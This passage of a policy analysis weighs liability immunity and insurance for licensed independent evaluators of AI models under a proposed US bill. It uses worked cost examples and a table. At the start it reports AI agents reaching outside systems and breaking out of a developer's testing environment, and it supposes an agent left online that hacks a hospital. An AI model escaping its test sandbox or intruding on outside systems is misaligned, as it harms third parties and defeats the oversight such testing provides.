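In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed incidents in which AI agents (models that can take actions on a computer) reached outside systems during tests. Representative Erin Houchin, a cosponsor, said an advanced AI system had just broken out of "its own developer's testing environment", according to Obernolte's office. An IVO could cause a similar accident if it ran its own tests.

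Suppose an IVO tests how well an agent can find security flaws and accidentally leaves it connected to the internet. The agent breaks into a hospital's booking system, and the hospital loses $3 million to repairs and canceled appointments. The damage is far below $1 billion and nobody is hurt, so the immunity does not apply. The hospital could sue for negligence, and the developer's permission to run the test would not be a defense.

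The IVO could also face new kinds of claims. Crowell & Moring describe two proposals, the AI Agent Accountability Act and Trahan's CLAIM Act, that would let people sue over hacking by AI agents. Both would apply to the operators of agents as well as their developers, and an IVO running a test might count as an operator.

If the agent caused more than $1 billion of damage, the IVO might become immune, because the bill's list of catastrophic risks includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But the definition covers risks from the developer's own development, storage, use or deployment of a model, and giving a model to an outsider mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment. A court might therefore decide that the immunity does not cover an accident in the IVO's test. If the court decided that it did, an IVO could owe the full amount for $900 million of damage but would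 owe nothing for $1.1 billion.

Smaller accidents like the one at the hospital may well be more common than catastrophes. The bill would do little to reassure an organization that fears small accidents, but insurance might help because the losses are small enough for an insurer to cover.

### The case for immunity and the case against it

Supporters' best argument is that without immunity, fear of ruinous liability could keep every qualified organization from seeking a license, and the requirement to hire an IVO would then never take effect. Under the bill, developers would not have to hire one until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO with capacity to take a client. The main rating agencies refused to accept expert liability in 2010, which shows that such a standoff can happen.

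There are other reasons to expect a shortage of evaluators. ARI president Brad Carson expects the market for IVOs to take years to develop. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who wants mandatory government reviews of powerful models, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace such reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Immunity might encourage existing experts to start an IVO, but it would not train more experts or give them clearances.

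Fear of lawsuits may also grow as the work becomes harder. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee and their behavior is harder to explain. Even careful evaluators would then miss more problems, and courts would find it harder to tell honest mistakes from careless ones. But the Under Secretary would have the same difficulty when deciding whether to revoke a license.

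Two supporters of the bill expect evaluators to have strong reasons other than lawsuits to be careful, although neither discusses the immunity. Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the IVO model, wants verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes" and praises the government's power to revoke their licenses. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, expects IVOs to compete for clients on their track records. He argues that no developer would want an IVO known for being slow or incompetent.

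Competition of this kind rewards whatever the developer values. A developer that wants to find its own weaknesses will look for a skilled IVO, but one in a hurry to release a model may prefer an IVO that asks few questions. Many factories in Gujarat similarly preferred lenient auditors.

The argument that evaluators need immunity to stay in business is weaker for IVOs than for many other testers. Their clients would be among the richest companies in the world and would be legally required to hire them, so an IVO could raise its fee to cover insurance and legal risk. This would work only if insurers would sell coverage, or if IVOs would bear the uninsured risk themselves for a high enough fee.

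### Three designs for a nonprofit and an audit firm

Suppose two IVOs, a nonprofit with $3 million of assets and an audit firm with $2 billion, are each deciding whether to spend another $500,000 on an assessment. The extra work would lower by 0.1 percentage points the chance of missing a flaw that causes $2 billion of harm. That would prevent $2 million of expected harm, so the work is worth doing.

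Suppose also that the license is worth $20 million of future income to either organization. If mistakes are discovered only after a disaster, the extra work reduces the chance of losing the license by the same 0.1 percentage points. If the Under Secretary regularly orders rechecks, mistakes are discovered much more often, and the extra work might reduce that chance by 5 percentage points. All these figures are invented, and the table assumes that an IVO that skips the work would be found negligent after a disaster.

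| Reason to do the extra work | Expected loss avoided by the nonprofit | Expected loss avoided by the audit firm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence suits | $3,000 | $2 million |
| Suits with a $50 million cap and required insurance, if the insurer adjusts the premium to the work | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Loss of license after a disaster | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Loss of license after regular rechecks | $1 million | $1 million |

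The threat of ordinary negligence suits would lead the audit firm to spend the $500,000, but not the nonprofit, which has too little to lose. Immunity would therefore reduce care much more at the firm than at the nonprofit. The cap with insurance would give both a reason to do some inexpensive extra work, but not work this expensive. Regular rechecks would lead both to spend the money, with or without lawsuits, if they were good enough to find the mistakes.

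The designs would also affect which organizations apply for a license. A single suit that cost $5 million to defend would bankrupt the nonprofit even if it won, so the nonprofit may benefit most from the rule that lets a judge dismiss a case before the expensive exchange of documents. The audit firm could afford the defense but would risk its other businesses for a small new source of income. It might refuse the work under an ordinary negligence standard but accept it if its liability were capped.

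A cap would require an insurance market that may not exist yet. If insurers put the annual chance of a full $50 million claim at 0.5 percent, the expected cost would be $250,000 a year. A $500,000 annual premium would be a heavy burden for the nonprofit but trivial for its client. But insurers have no record of AI catastrophes on which to base prices and might refuse coverage. A cap tied to the available coverage, like the SAFETY Act's, could then be very low.

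None of these designs would provide much compensation for a $2 billion disaster if the nonprofit had done the assessment. Without a shield, the nonprofit could pay $3 million, or 0.15 percent of the harm. With the cap, insurance would pay up to $50 million, or 2.5 percent. The audit firm could pay far more under ordinary negligence, though a judgment for the full amount would take all its assets. In every case, most of the money would have to come from the developer.

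Congress could also make immunity depend on whether the IVO followed its approved plan and the Under Secretary's rules. The July bill already treats compliance as proof of no willful misconduct, but it also gives immunity to careless IVOs that broke the rules. A narrower immunity would reassure careful evaluators while letting victims sue those that skipped required work. It would cost more to administer, because victims would need some access to an IVO's records before a judge could decide whether it had complied. An independent recheck soon after each assessment could provide evidence of compliance before anyone was hurt.
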